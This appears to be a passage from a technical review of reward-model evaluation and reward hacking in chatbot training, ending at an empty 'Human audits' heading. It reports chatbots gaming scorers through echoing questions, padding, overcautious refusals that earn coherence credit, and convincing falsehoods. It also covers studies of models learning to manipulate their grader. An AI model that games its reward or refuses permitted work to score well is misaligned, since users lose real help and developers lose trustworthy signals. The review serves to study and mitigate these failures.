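Huo and colleagues built the benchmark MRMBench from human ratings. It covers harmlessness and the five HelpSteer criteria, including correctness and coherence, but has no separate relevance test. They test a scorer by training a new linear classifier on its hidden states rather than by comparing scores. The classifier predicts the human label from the hidden state that the scorer uses to compute its score, and the scorer itself stays unchanged. The easy version has two labels, such as correct and incorrect, and the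 hard version adds a middle one. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy for four public scorers and a baseline.

| Scorer | Correctness, easy | Correctness, hard | Coherence, easy | Coherence, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B | 72.6 | 51.5 | 69.9 | 68.6 |
| QRM-LLaMA-3.1-8B-v2 | 70.3 | 49.3 | 69.6 | 68.6 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 72.1 | 47.0 | 72.7 | 72.6 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 74.5 | 28.2 | 72.6 | 21.4 |
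| Baseline (Llama 3.1 8B Instruct) | 69.4 | 46.5 | 67.0 | 67.6 |

No scorer ranked high on all six criteria. On correctness, the public scorers beat the baseline by at most about five points, and even the best of them struggled to distinguish partly correct replies from correct and incorrect ones.

Coherence accuracy barely fell in the hard version for most scorers, which Huo and colleagues attribute to scorers already being good at it. But the scorers' classifiers may instead have learned to choose the most common label every time. That would explain why several unrelated scorers get about 72.6% on coherence and most get almost exactly 90.9% on complexity. It would also fit the lack of variation in HelpSteer's coherence ratings. If this explanation is right, the coherence results reveal little about the scorers.

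A hidden state can also contain information that does not affect the final score. A scorer might do well on the correctness test and still give a false but well-written reply the higher score, so this kind of test complements accuracy on pairs but cannot replace it.

Huo and colleagues found that a scorer's MRMBench results predicted how well it would train a chatbot. They trained ten scorers, using two Llama models and five amounts of preference data from 50,000 to 400,000 examples, and then trained a chatbot with each. On every criterion, the scorer's accuracy on the hard version of MRMBench had a correlation above 0.8 with the chatbot's win rate against its starting version. But these scorers differed mainly in how much data they had, and more data probably improved both results. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence that MRMBench can help people choose between scorers of different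 designs.

Huo and colleagues also grouped the hidden states of labelled replies into clusters. During PPO, they skipped any reply whose hidden state was far from every cluster, because they expected its score to be less reliable. The resulting chatbot had a win rate of 62.5%, compared with 57.3% for ordinary PPO and 54.3% when they skipped the same number of replies at random.

### How well accuracy predicts the result

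The answer depends on how developers use the scorer. Malik and colleagues tested 113 scorers in best-of-n sampling, where each scorer picked the best of 16 replies to each prompt from seven benchmarks. Scorers' results on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the replies they picked. Factuality was the most predictive of RewardBench 2's domains. Focus was less predictive, but none of the seven benchmarks directly measured relevance.

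The link between a scorer's RewardBench 2 result and the quality of the chatbot it trained was much weaker in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used 17 scorers to train the same chatbot with PPO. The chatbot started with an average of 54.1 on nine benchmarks, and DPO on similar preference data raised it to 60.3. RewardBench 2 identified the worst scorers, but those with results from 49.8 to 68.5 produced chatbots of about the same quality, close to the DPO result. Some of the highest-ranked scorers barely improved the chatbot. These started from a different language model than the chatbot, though both models descended from the same base model. The chatbot also did worse when the scorer's training prompts differed from the PPO prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a high-ranking scorer's training recipe to their own model rather than download the scorer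 itself.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) also reports that a higher RewardBench score did not necessarily lead to a better chatbot. Training with a 7-billion-parameter scorer tended to make replies longer, while a 72-billion-parameter scorer kept their length much more stable and gave better results. In *R-Align*, two judges with comparable benchmark results were each used to train a copy of the same 8-billion-parameter chatbot. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one chatbot kept improving while the other's performance collapsed.

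Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that the most accurate scorer may not train the best chatbot. They trained scorers for relevance, factuality and completeness on QA-Feedback and kept versions from different points in training. Accuracy ranged from 49% to 69% for relevance, 64% to 77% for factuality and 44% to 70% for completeness. They then used these versions to train three sizes of T5, an older language model, with PPO, and stopped a run if the model moved too far from its starting point. For each criterion, a moderately accurate scorer produced the best chatbot.

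Highly accurate scorers may lead to overfitting, while moderately accurate ones may give more suitable rewards. However, the rewards follow no common pattern across criteria. Compared with the most accurate scorer, the one that trained the best chatbot gave rewards that were higher and more variable for relevance, higher but less variable for factuality, and lower but more variable for completeness.

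The evidence for the paradox is also weak. The chatbots were graded by other scorers, which had the same 70–78% accuracy as Wu and colleagues' own, and no people checked the results. Chen and colleagues also looked for the top-performing runs. If twenty scorers all trained equally good chatbots, the most accurate scorer's chatbot would come first by chance only one time in twenty, so it is not surprising that the winning scorer came from the middle of the accuracy range. The study is better evidence that a few extra points of accuracy may make no difference than that they make the chatbot worse.

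### Why a perfect ranking can train a chatbot slowly

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains more clearly why an accurate scorer may not train a better chatbot. Reinforcement learning makes a reply more likely when it scores above the average for the chatbot's replies, and the size of the change depends on how far above. If a scorer gives all the likely replies nearly the same score, each update changes the chatbot very little, even if the scorer ranks the replies perfectly.

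Suppose a chatbot has three possible replies to the question of how long Jupiter takes to orbit the Sun. One scorer ranks them perfectly but gives them nearly equal scores. The other spreads its scores widely but wrongly prefers the false period to the true remark about moons, so it gets only two of the three pairs right. In a simple policy with a separate logit for each reply, one training step of size 1 changes each logit by

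change = π(y) · (r(y) − average score)

where π(y) is the reply's current probability.

| Reply | True quality | Probability before | Narrow scorer's score | Probability after | Wide scorer's score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right period | 1 | 20% | 0.52 | 20.1% | 0.90 | 22.8% |
| Jupiter's moons | 0.5 | 40% | 0.50 | 40.1% | 0.10 | 37.1% |
| Wrong period | 0 | 40% | 0.48 | 39.8% | 0.30 | 40.1% |

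For the right period, the narrow scorer's average is 0.496, so the logit changes by 0.2 × 0.024, or 0.0048. The wide scorer's average is 0.34, so the logit changes by 0.2 × 0.56, or 0.112. One step raises the chatbot's average true quality from 0.400 to 0.402 with the narrow scorer and to 0.413 with the wide scorer, a gain about eight times as large. The wide scorer's mistake also makes the false reply slightly more likely.

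The narrow scorer is better for best-of-n sampling, which uses only the order of the scores. If the chatbot writes two replies, there is a 32% chance that one is about the moons and the other has the wrong period. In that case, the narrow scorer picks the better reply and the wide scorer picks the worse one. This difference helps explain why benchmark accuracy predicted success much better for best-of-n than for PPO in Malik and colleagues' tests.

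Razin and colleagues measure the spread of scores by the reward variance. For each prompt, this is the average squared distance between a reply's score and the mean score, taken over the replies the current chatbot would write. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3, so if the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is 10 times longer.

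Multiplying every score by 10 multiplies the variance by 100 without adding any information, so scorers have to be on a common scale before their variances can be compared. Even on a common scale, a scorer's spread may be narrow where it matters for training. For example, the scorer may separate gibberish from good writing by a wide margin but give nearly equal scores to the fluent replies the chatbot produces.

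In their main experiment, they used ArmoRM as a stand-in for true quality and trained five scorers on its preferences. The scorers differed in how many of their training prompts came with replies from the chatbot they would later train, with the rest using replies from UltraFeedback. They also made a scorer that ranked replies exactly as ArmoRM did but with much smaller gaps between scores.

| Scorer | Reward variance | Accuracy on the chatbot's replies | Accuracy on UltraFeedback replies |
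|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the chatbot's replies | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, small gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The scorer that ranked replies perfectly but gave them scores that were close together improved a 2.8-billion-parameter chatbot much more slowly than less accurate scorers did. In the first two passes through the prompts, one of the learned scorers raised true quality faster than ArmoRM itself. That advantage may not last, since with longer training the gains from a learned scorer level off sooner and can reverse.

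After one pass, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true quality. Accuracy correlated negatively with that gain, at −0.28 when measured on the chatbot's replies and −0.51 on UltraFeedback's. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These figures come from only a handful of scorers, and the artificial one with small gaps contributes to the negative correlations. Accurate scorers are usually harder for a chatbot to exploit, and Razin and colleagues do not conclude that accuracy is harmful.

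The two accuracy columns matter more in practice. Of the five scorers, the one that had never seen the chatbot's replies is the most accurate on UltraFeedback but the least accurate on the replies it has to judge in training. A developer testing on UltraFeedback would choose it. In the experiments, scorers with high accuracy on UltraFeedback and low accuracy on the chatbot's replies trained chatbots poorly and tended to cause reward hacking, in which the chatbot exploits the scorer's mistakes.

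A wide spread of scores is not enough either. When Razin and colleagues trained several chatbots with four public scorers, RM-Gemma-2B had the largest variance every time and produced the largest rise in its own score. But it was inaccurate, with 65.4 on RewardBench, so the chatbots' true quality did not rise to match. The best of the four scorers differed from one chatbot to another, so no single ranking of scorers can be right for every chatbot.

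*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, shows that an error in scoring a reply has almost no effect if the chatbot hardly ever writes that reply, and that a score that is too low can even help. Suppose the chatbot gives the right orbital period 1% of the time, talks about the moons 59% of the time and gives the wrong period otherwise. With the true qualities as rewards, the first update raises the logit for the moons about 17 times as much as the one for the right period. Average quality climbs towards 0.5 and then stalls, because the chatbot almost always talks about the moons. A scorer that gave the moons 0 would avoid this stall.

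Shang and colleagues used the theory to design versions of accuracy that weight each error by the harm it is expected to do. These usually predicted the trained chatbot's quality better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

### Judges that reason and judges that answer directly

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, judges that reasoned before choosing between two stories were more accurate at every size than those that answered directly. Raychev and colleagues then used both kinds to train chatbots.

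To measure true quality, the researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter reference judge on 21,000 pairs of stories from Reddit, treating the story with more votes as the better one. The judge agreed with the votes on 79% of 1,000 other pairs. It then labelled another set of story pairs to train the smaller judges.

The chatbots learned through online DPO. At each step, the current chatbot wrote two stories for a prompt, and the judge compared them in both orders. If the two verdicts did not cancel out, training made the preferred story more likely and the other less likely. Every ten steps, the researchers saved a set of the chatbot's stories, and they used the gold evaluator's comparisons to give each set an Elo rating. A lead of d points corresponds to an expected win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)).

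The table gives the lead of the chatbot trained by the direct judge, with each chatbot at its highest rating.

| Chatbot size | Judge size | Lead in Elo points | 95% interval | Expected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 | 45% |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 | 66% |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 | 56% |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 | 70% |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 | 69% |
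| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 | 56% |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 | 82% |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 | 85% |

The direct judge trained the better chatbot in seven of the eight settings, and in five of them the interval excluded zero. Its chatbots were also more stable, losing an average of 60 points between their peak and the end of training, compared with 130 for those trained by reasoning judges.

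Accuracy was an unreliable guide even among versions of the same judge. A 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge reached 79.2% accuracy after 250 training steps and 82.3% after 300, but the earlier version trained the better chatbot. Size was a more useful guide, especially among direct judges, where larger ones trained better chatbots and the gains continued when the judge was bigger than the chatbot. Reasoning judges also improved with size, but less consistently, and the 8-billion-parameter judge did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one.

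The study does not establish that reasoning makes a judge worse for training. The direct judges learned by supervised fine-tuning and the reasoning judges by reinforcement learning, so the training method could be the cause. The gold evaluator also answers directly and belongs to the same Qwen3 family as all the other models, so it may share preferences with the direct judges that people do not have. Its 79% agreement with Reddit votes on stories by people does not guarantee that it can judge a trained chatbot's stories. The intervals in the table reflect uncertainty in the comparisons, but not how much the results would change if the researchers repeated the training.

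The same 1,000 validation records were used to measure the accuracy of the gold evaluator and the smaller judges, and to supply the prompts for testing the chatbots. The three results are therefore not independent, and any peculiarity of those prompts would affect all of them.

A check with a different judge, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, was inconclusive. It preferred the direct judge's chatbot in 42 of 80 comparisons (52.5%, with a 95% interval from 41.7% to 63.1%). Another reason for doubt is that, when both chatbot and judge had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories from the direct judge's highest-rated chatbot began with the same line. The gold evaluator could not penalise this repetition because it compared stories two at a time.

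All the study's main experiments used creative writing, where nobody can check an answer. The results might differ for factual questions, since written reasoning can help a judge find errors. Still, the study's findings and the PPO results from Malik and colleagues support the conclusion that developers should not pick a scorer for training on accuracy alone.

### What to measure before a full training run

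A public benchmark is still a sensible first filter, because very inaccurate scorers tend to train poor chatbots. The most useful accuracy figure, though, comes from the current chatbot's own replies. A developer can sample two replies to each of 400 new prompts, have people choose the better one separately for relevance, coherence and correctness, and compare their choices with the scores. If the scorer is right about 70% of the time, 400 pairs give a standard error of 2.3 percentage points. This is precise enough to reject a scorer that is close to guessing, but not to distinguish two scorers whose accuracies differ by a point or two. The developer should repeat the test as the chatbot changes.

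A developer can measure the spread of scores without human labels by drawing about ten replies to each prompt, calculating the standard deviation of their scores, and averaging it over the prompts. To compare scorers, the developer should divide each scorer's average by the typical gap between its scores for two replies to the same prompt in a fixed reference set. Gaps between different prompts would be misleading because Bradley–Terry scores can have a different offset for each prompt. The developer should also score reworded versions of the same reply. If rewording changes the score as much as replacing a wrong answer with a right one, most of the spread is noise. This check is more important with GRPO, because its standardisation enlarges small random differences along with real ones.

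The last step is to train the chatbot briefly with each of the two or three most promising scorers. Reviewers should compare replies from several checkpoints with the starting chatbot's, without knowing which is which. They need sources and enough time to check facts. With 400 comparisons, a win rate of 55% is two standard errors above an even split, so a smaller improvement could easily be luck. Reviewers should also read a batch of replies from the same checkpoint together, so that they notice if many begin with the same line.

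## How does a chatbot learn to exploit its scorer, and what limits this?

A chatbot can exploit its scorer's mistakes without detecting them, because reinforcement learning makes high-scoring replies more likely, whether they are good or the scorer overrates them. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the most common result as excess length, politeness, formatting and other surface features, which are easier to produce than better reasoning.

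Even purely random errors make high scores misleading. Suppose a score is the sum of a reply's true quality and an unrelated error, both normally distributed. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive the quality to expect from a reply with score s:

expected quality = average quality + (s − average score) · V_q / (V_q + V_e)

Here V_q is the variance of quality and V_e is the variance of the error. If the two are equal, a reply that scores 2 points above the mean is, on average, only 1 point better than the mean, and the other point is error. High scores are therefore too optimistic, but a higher score still means a better reply on average.

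True quality can fall while scores rise only if the scorer's errors follow some other pattern. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to replies unlike any in the scorer's training data. For example, a scorer that has learned to reward length may keep doing so far beyond the point where extra length helps. The score then continues to rise while true quality stalls or falls, which is called overoptimisation.

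### The overoptimisation curve

Measuring this effect with human raters would take a very large number of labels, so Gao and colleagues used the 6-billion-parameter InstructGPT reward model as a gold evaluator, whose scores stood in for true quality. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and the team used 90,000 of them to train smaller scorers with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter chatbot against each smaller scorer and recorded the gold evaluator's score throughout.

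Two formulas fitted the results. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting chatbot, the gain in true quality is

best-of-n sampling: d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d)

The coefficient a sets the initial gain, and b sets how quickly the scorer's errors reduce it. Both depend on the scorer and have different values for the two methods. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, where log is the natural logarithm.

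If a = 1 and b = 0.25, for example, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) = 2, where the KL divergence is 4. This corresponds to about 147 samples.

| Replies sampled | KL divergence | d | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Sixteen samples give 90% of the largest possible gain with about a ninth of the computation needed to reach it. With a worse scorer, for which b is 0.5, the gain peaks at about 6 samples and is half as large.

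For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1). With a = 1 and b = 0.25, d is about 20. Raising b to 0.30 halves d to about 10 and reduces the KL divergence at the peak from roughly 400 to 106. A small error in estimating the coefficients can therefore put the predicted stopping point far from the real one, so measuring quality during the run is safer.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger scorers had a smaller b, so a chatbot could be optimised further against them before its true quality fell. Scorers trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons helped, but repeating the same comparisons four times did not. A 6-billion-parameter chatbot gained less from the scorer than the smaller chatbot,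 but its true quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve a similar improvement, so a KL limit that suits one method is little help in setting the limit for the other.

The experiment leaves out human raters' mistakes. If raters believe a confident falsehood, a scorer that rewards it is reproducing their labels correctly, and a gold evaluator trained on such labels would also score it highly. Overoptimisation against real human judgement could therefore begin earlier than it does in these curves.

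### What later work confirms and revises

Overoptimization also occurs in methods that train the chatbot directly on preference pairs, and the reinforcement learning formula also fits these cases. Since these methods have no separate scorer, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's comparisons to measure quality. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve.

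Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their mathematical model, the largest achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√min(K, log M)

where K is the permitted KL divergence and M is the number of comparisons. The reasoning is that M comparisons involve at most 2M replies, and the labels contain no information about any others. The best of 2M normally distributed values exceeds the average by an amount that grows only with the square root of log M. Once K exceeds log M, moving further from the starting chatbot cannot bring more real improvement.

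The test used a 70-billion-parameter gold evaluator and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). For the smallest scorer, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, log M explained 99.0% and √M explained 80.3%. The returns from more data clearly diminish, but the first two curves are too close to tell apart for this scorer. For two larger scorers, √log M fitted significantly better than log M.

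If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, where M is the number of comparisons, raising M from 600 to 300,000 would increase the gain by only about 40%. Ten times as many comparisons would justify raising the KL limit by about 2.3. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n and an idealised mathematical version of reinforcement learning, but did not train a chatbot. They added new prompts whenever they added comparisons, so part of the benefit may come from the variety of prompts.

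Gao and colleagues warned that their trends might break down if a chatbot became capable of deliberately manipulating its scorer. To test for this, Apollo Research and OpenAI developed a method that uses invented documents to teach a model the preferences of its grader and of other authorities, then measures whose preferences the model follows at different stages of reinforcement learning. vigji tried to reproduce their effect in Olmo 3, an open model trained with verifiable rewards, but did not find it (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, December 2026). One negative result on one model cannot settle the question, but all the exploitation described below can arise from ordinary trial and error.

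### How a chatbot can game each criterion

A chatbot can look relevant by echoing the user, since a reply that repeats the question is always on the same subject. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) documents this behaviour in models trained to write the next turn of a conversation, with a 3-billion-parameter language model as the judge. The models repeated recent turns word for word, needlessly reaffirmed details, asked superfluous questions, wrote implausibly long replies and offered several alternative replies in parentheses. These tricks worked less well on a much stronger judge, Claude Opus 4.5, which was too expensive to use in training. The judge used in training was not a dedicated relevance scorer, so this shows that echoing can earn reward, but not how strongly a relevance score alone would encourage it.

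The easiest way for a chatbot to score well on coherence is probably to give a bland, safe reply. "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" is perfectly clear and consistent, so it deserves full marks on HelpSteer2's coherence scale. The closest documented cases are in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), which lists overcautious and overlong replies among its examples of reward hacking in general dialogue. In one example, the chatbot apologises, refuses to give information about self-harm and then lists healthy ways to manage stress. These examples do not isolate a coherence score, so the idea that chatbots game coherence with bland replies is more a reasonable prediction than an established finding.

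The best evidence of exploitation concerns correctness, because people and scorers often cannot check a claim. Earlier experiments found that training on human feedback made wrong answers more convincing to raters, and that scorers preferred plain wrong answers to hedged ones. A chatbot can also exploit the way raters check. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), models trained on 60,000 comparisons of summaries mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Raters preferred these summaries to human-written ones, but not to a simple baseline that copied the first three sentences. The copied sentences were accurate, but they succeeded partly because they were easy to verify, as some raters looked for copied text as a quick check of accuracy.

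Judges that write critiques can exploit their own training reward in the same way. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang and colleagues first rewarded a judge for covering the points in a human critique. The judge learned to make too many points, which raised its reward but lowered its benchmark results. A measure that also penalised surplus points worked better, but after long training the judge began to repeat identical critiques. The researchers then instructed the model that compared the critiques to check for repetition first.

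### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) explains how a small stylistic reward led several versions of ChatGPT to increasingly use metaphors about goblins, gremlins and other creatures.

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and the company was checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the company to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not seem especially alarming at the time.

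ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins grew with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found that it was concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all replies but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so its replies averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other replies. Its system prompt included an instruction to use playful language, which explained part of the difference.

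OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare replies from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with replies to the same tasks that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out, because it tended to score the replies with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. OpenAI did not publish how much higher the scores were, but a small advantage across many tasks would be enough to establish a habit.

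The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but as training went on, use of the words rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. Reuse of the model's own text probably strengthened the effect. Replies containing the words entered the supervised fine-tuning data, which made later models more likely to write them. OpenAI found many such examples in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

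OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then. It never offered the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress mentions of goblins.

The comparison of scores and the spread of goblin mentions beyond the Nerdy prompt are good evidence that the reward contributed to the habit. The fall in mentions after OpenAI withdrew the personality is weaker evidence, because the prompt that encouraged playful language disappeared at the same time. The mentions did little harm, unlike the flattery in the GPT-4o update. But no evaluation or training metric had revealed them, and a less noticeable habit could have lasted longer.

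A small experiment suggests why a habit like this can spread. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a tiny language model to multiply single digits. For each of 64 problems, a checker accepted the right answer and one particular wrong answer. The accepted wrong answer was different for every problem in some runs and shared by many problems in others. The checker made the same number of mistakes in both cases.

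Before reinforcement learning, 12.8% of the model's accepted answers were wrong. After training, the share was 2.5% when every problem had a different wrong answer and 16.0% when all the problems shared one. Because the model uses the same parameters for every problem, it becomes more likely to repeat a wrong answer elsewhere when the scorer accepts it on one problem, and less likely when the scorer rejects it. This effect disappeared when each problem had its own parameters.

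The 16.0% is an average over ten runs that varied widely, and five of them ended below the starting level. With a learning rate three times as high, all ten runs ended above it. A multiplication table is very different from conversation, but the goblin reward similarly favoured the same words on many different tasks, and few tasks would have penalised them.

### KL penalties

Ziegler and colleagues adopted the KL penalty from earlier work on dialogue and music. They warned that without a constraint, a model rewarded for positive sentiment would produce incoherent text. In their style experiments, people judged only the style, and the team relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. A KL penalty can therefore partly replace a coherence scorer.

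A fixed penalty size β can lead to quite different KL divergences in different runs, so in some experiments a program adjusted β automatically. At each step, it raised β by up to 2% if the divergence was above its target and lowered β by up to 2% if it was below.

The penalty's measured benefit is smaller than its wide use might suggest. Gao and colleagues found that, with or without the penalty, true quality depended only on how far the chatbot had moved from its starting point, measured by KL divergence. The penalty therefore worked like stopping training early. At a given divergence, it raised the scorer's rating but not true quality, which widened the gap between the two. The researchers caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

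The penalty also limits the size of a change and not its direction. Suppose a chatbot includes a certain pet word in 1% of its replies, and training raises this to 20% while changing nothing else. The KL divergence is

0.2 · log(0.20/0.01) + 0.8 · log(0.80/0.99) = 0.43

This is about a tenth of the divergence at the best-of-n peak in the earlier example. A KL limit loose enough to allow useful learning would hardly restrain a habit like the goblins.

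### Combining several scorers

If several scorers make different mistakes, a reply that gets too high a score from one may not get it from the others. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) used the lowest of three scores as the reward. They also tried one language model with three small output layers, which needed less memory and training time than three separate models. With a single scorer, the gold evaluator's rating of the replies rose and then fell during PPO. The scorer with three output layers limited the fall about as well as three separate models did. Its 1.3-billion-parameter language model and the gold evaluator came from the same family, so the experiment could have missed errors common to that family.

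Scorers that learn from similar data make many of the same mistakes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, describe what averaging can achieve in that case. If J scorers have errors of equal variance and an average correlation of ρ, averaging them reduces the error as much as this number of independent scorers would:

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

If the errors of any two scorers have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five scorers reduces the error variance only as much as averaging about 1.7 independent ones. A hundred scorers are equivalent to about 1.98 independent ones, and no number of scorers is equivalent to more than 2.

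Disagreement between the scorers does not reveal the errors they share. If raters trusted a confident tone and all the scorers learned from their labels, they will all give a confident false reply a high score. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can detect such an error, so a developer needs an outside measure of quality. A single stronger judge is not enough, because its own random mistakes look exactly like errors that all the scorers share. Two outside measures with independent errors, such as a check run by a program and a separate judge, avoid this problem.

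### Length penalties

Long replies are among the easiest hacks to notice, and a developer can subtract points for length. Evidence suggests that this changes how the chatbot exploits the scorer more than it reduces the exploitation. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, a reward based on length introduced new hacks. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that a length correction changed the relationship between KL divergence and win rate but did not eliminate overoptimisation, and may have made it worse.

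A length penalty can still be worthwhile when users want shorter answers. But it cannot distinguish padding from necessary detail, so developers should check that the shorter answers are still as complete.

### Updating the scorer on new replies

Since a scorer is least reliable on unfamiliar replies, developers can label replies from the current chatbot and retrain the scorer on them. Ziegler and colleagues retrained theirs 19 times during reinforcement learning. Raters preferred the resulting model's summaries of Reddit posts 71% of the time over those of a model whose scorer had learned only from the original model's summaries. The model trained without scorer updates often wrote inaccurate summaries. On the simpler task of continuing a text in a certain style, updating the scorer made no clear difference.

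Gao and colleagues use their reinforcement learning formula to estimate the benefit of replacing the scorer during training. If a chatbot covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a new scorer for each, true quality rises by an extra b · d · log k. With b = 0.25 and d = 4, four stages add about 1.4 to a gain of 2.6. The estimate assumes that every new scorer has the same coefficients and that the distances simply add up, which they had not tested.

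In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) update the scorer without new human labels, which are expensive. Their scorer also takes the chatbot's hidden states as input, and these change as the chatbot learns. After each training step, the method treats the highest- and lowest-scoring replies to each prompt as a preference pair and retrains a small part of the scorer. Win rates rose by 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2, a chatbot benchmark, and by 2.9 to 6.1 points after correction for length. The weakness is that the scorer supplies its own labels, so if it scores a confident falsehood highest, the update will treat the falsehood as the better reply.

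Even updates with accurate labels can damage a scorer. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, study scorers for one part of a task when developers test them against success on the whole task. Suppose a reply succeeds only if it is both relevant and correct. The usual test measures how often a scorer ranks a random success above a random failure, a figure called AUC, for which guessing gives 0.5. If q is the share of failed replies that are nevertheless relevant, a perfect relevance scorer has an AUC of

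1 − q/2

Early in training, the share of the chatbot's failures that are relevant but wrong, q, might be 0.2, and a scorer that judges relevance perfectly has an AUC of 0.90. Once the chatbot has learned to stay on topic, nearly all its failures are of this kind. At q = 0.96, the scorer's AUC is 0.52, barely better than chance, even though it still judges relevance perfectly.

The same thing happened to a scorer that checked the format of answers to mathematics problems. As the share of answers in the right format rose from 42% to 98%, the scorer's AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.51. When the researchers tested it only on format failures, its AUC was still 0.995.

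A developer who reads the low figure as a fault might retrain the relevance scorer on new replies labelled as good or bad overall. The scorer would then learn to predict correctness and get worse at judging relevance. Labelling relevance separately helps only if some of the new replies are irrelevant. In an experiment with an electrocardiogram benchmark, retraining on overall success made the scorer worse at its own task in every comparison, and keeping old failures in the data prevented this. Developers should therefore keep the old examples when they add new replies, and test each scorer on labels for its own criterion.

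### Checklists and automatic checks

A judge that gives a general score can reward a reply for any quality. Weng and colleagues limit this with checklists. Before the chatbot has written any replies, a language model reads only the prompt and writes a weighted list of requirements. A judge later marks each requirement as met (1), partly met (0.5) or not met (0), and the checklist score is the weighted average. The judge uses the same list for every reply to the prompt, so a persuasive reply cannot change the requirements.

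Combining the checklist score with program checks and an overall mark raised a 35-billion-parameter judge's average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 80.0 to 85.1. Accuracy improved more on precise instructions (from 61.8 to 71.0) than on factuality (from 76.8 to 79.5). Reinforcement learning with the combined reward raised a 4-billion-parameter chatbot's average on five benchmarks from 51.4 to 60.1 and a 30-billion-parameter chatbot's from 60.7 to 65.4.

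The small gain on factuality makes sense because a checklist can require a reply to give Jupiter's orbital period, but the judge still needs the correct figure to check it. A chatbot could also satisfy every item with a reply that is poor overall, which is why Weng and colleagues keep the overall mark.

An automatic check is much harder to fool when it has the right answer, but it rewards only what it checks. A program that compares final answers gives full marks to a correct guess with invented reasoning, and one that counts words accepts any text of the right length.

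The choice of which checker mistakes to fix can matter more than the number fixed. In the multiplication experiments, Li and colleagues compared two repairs that removed the same number of mistakes, and the resulting models differed by up to 38 percentage points in true accuracy. They recommend first fixing the wrong answers that the model already gives to many different prompts. For a chatbot, that would mean looking for phrases and habits that recur across topics before correcting isolated scoring errors.

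### Human audits

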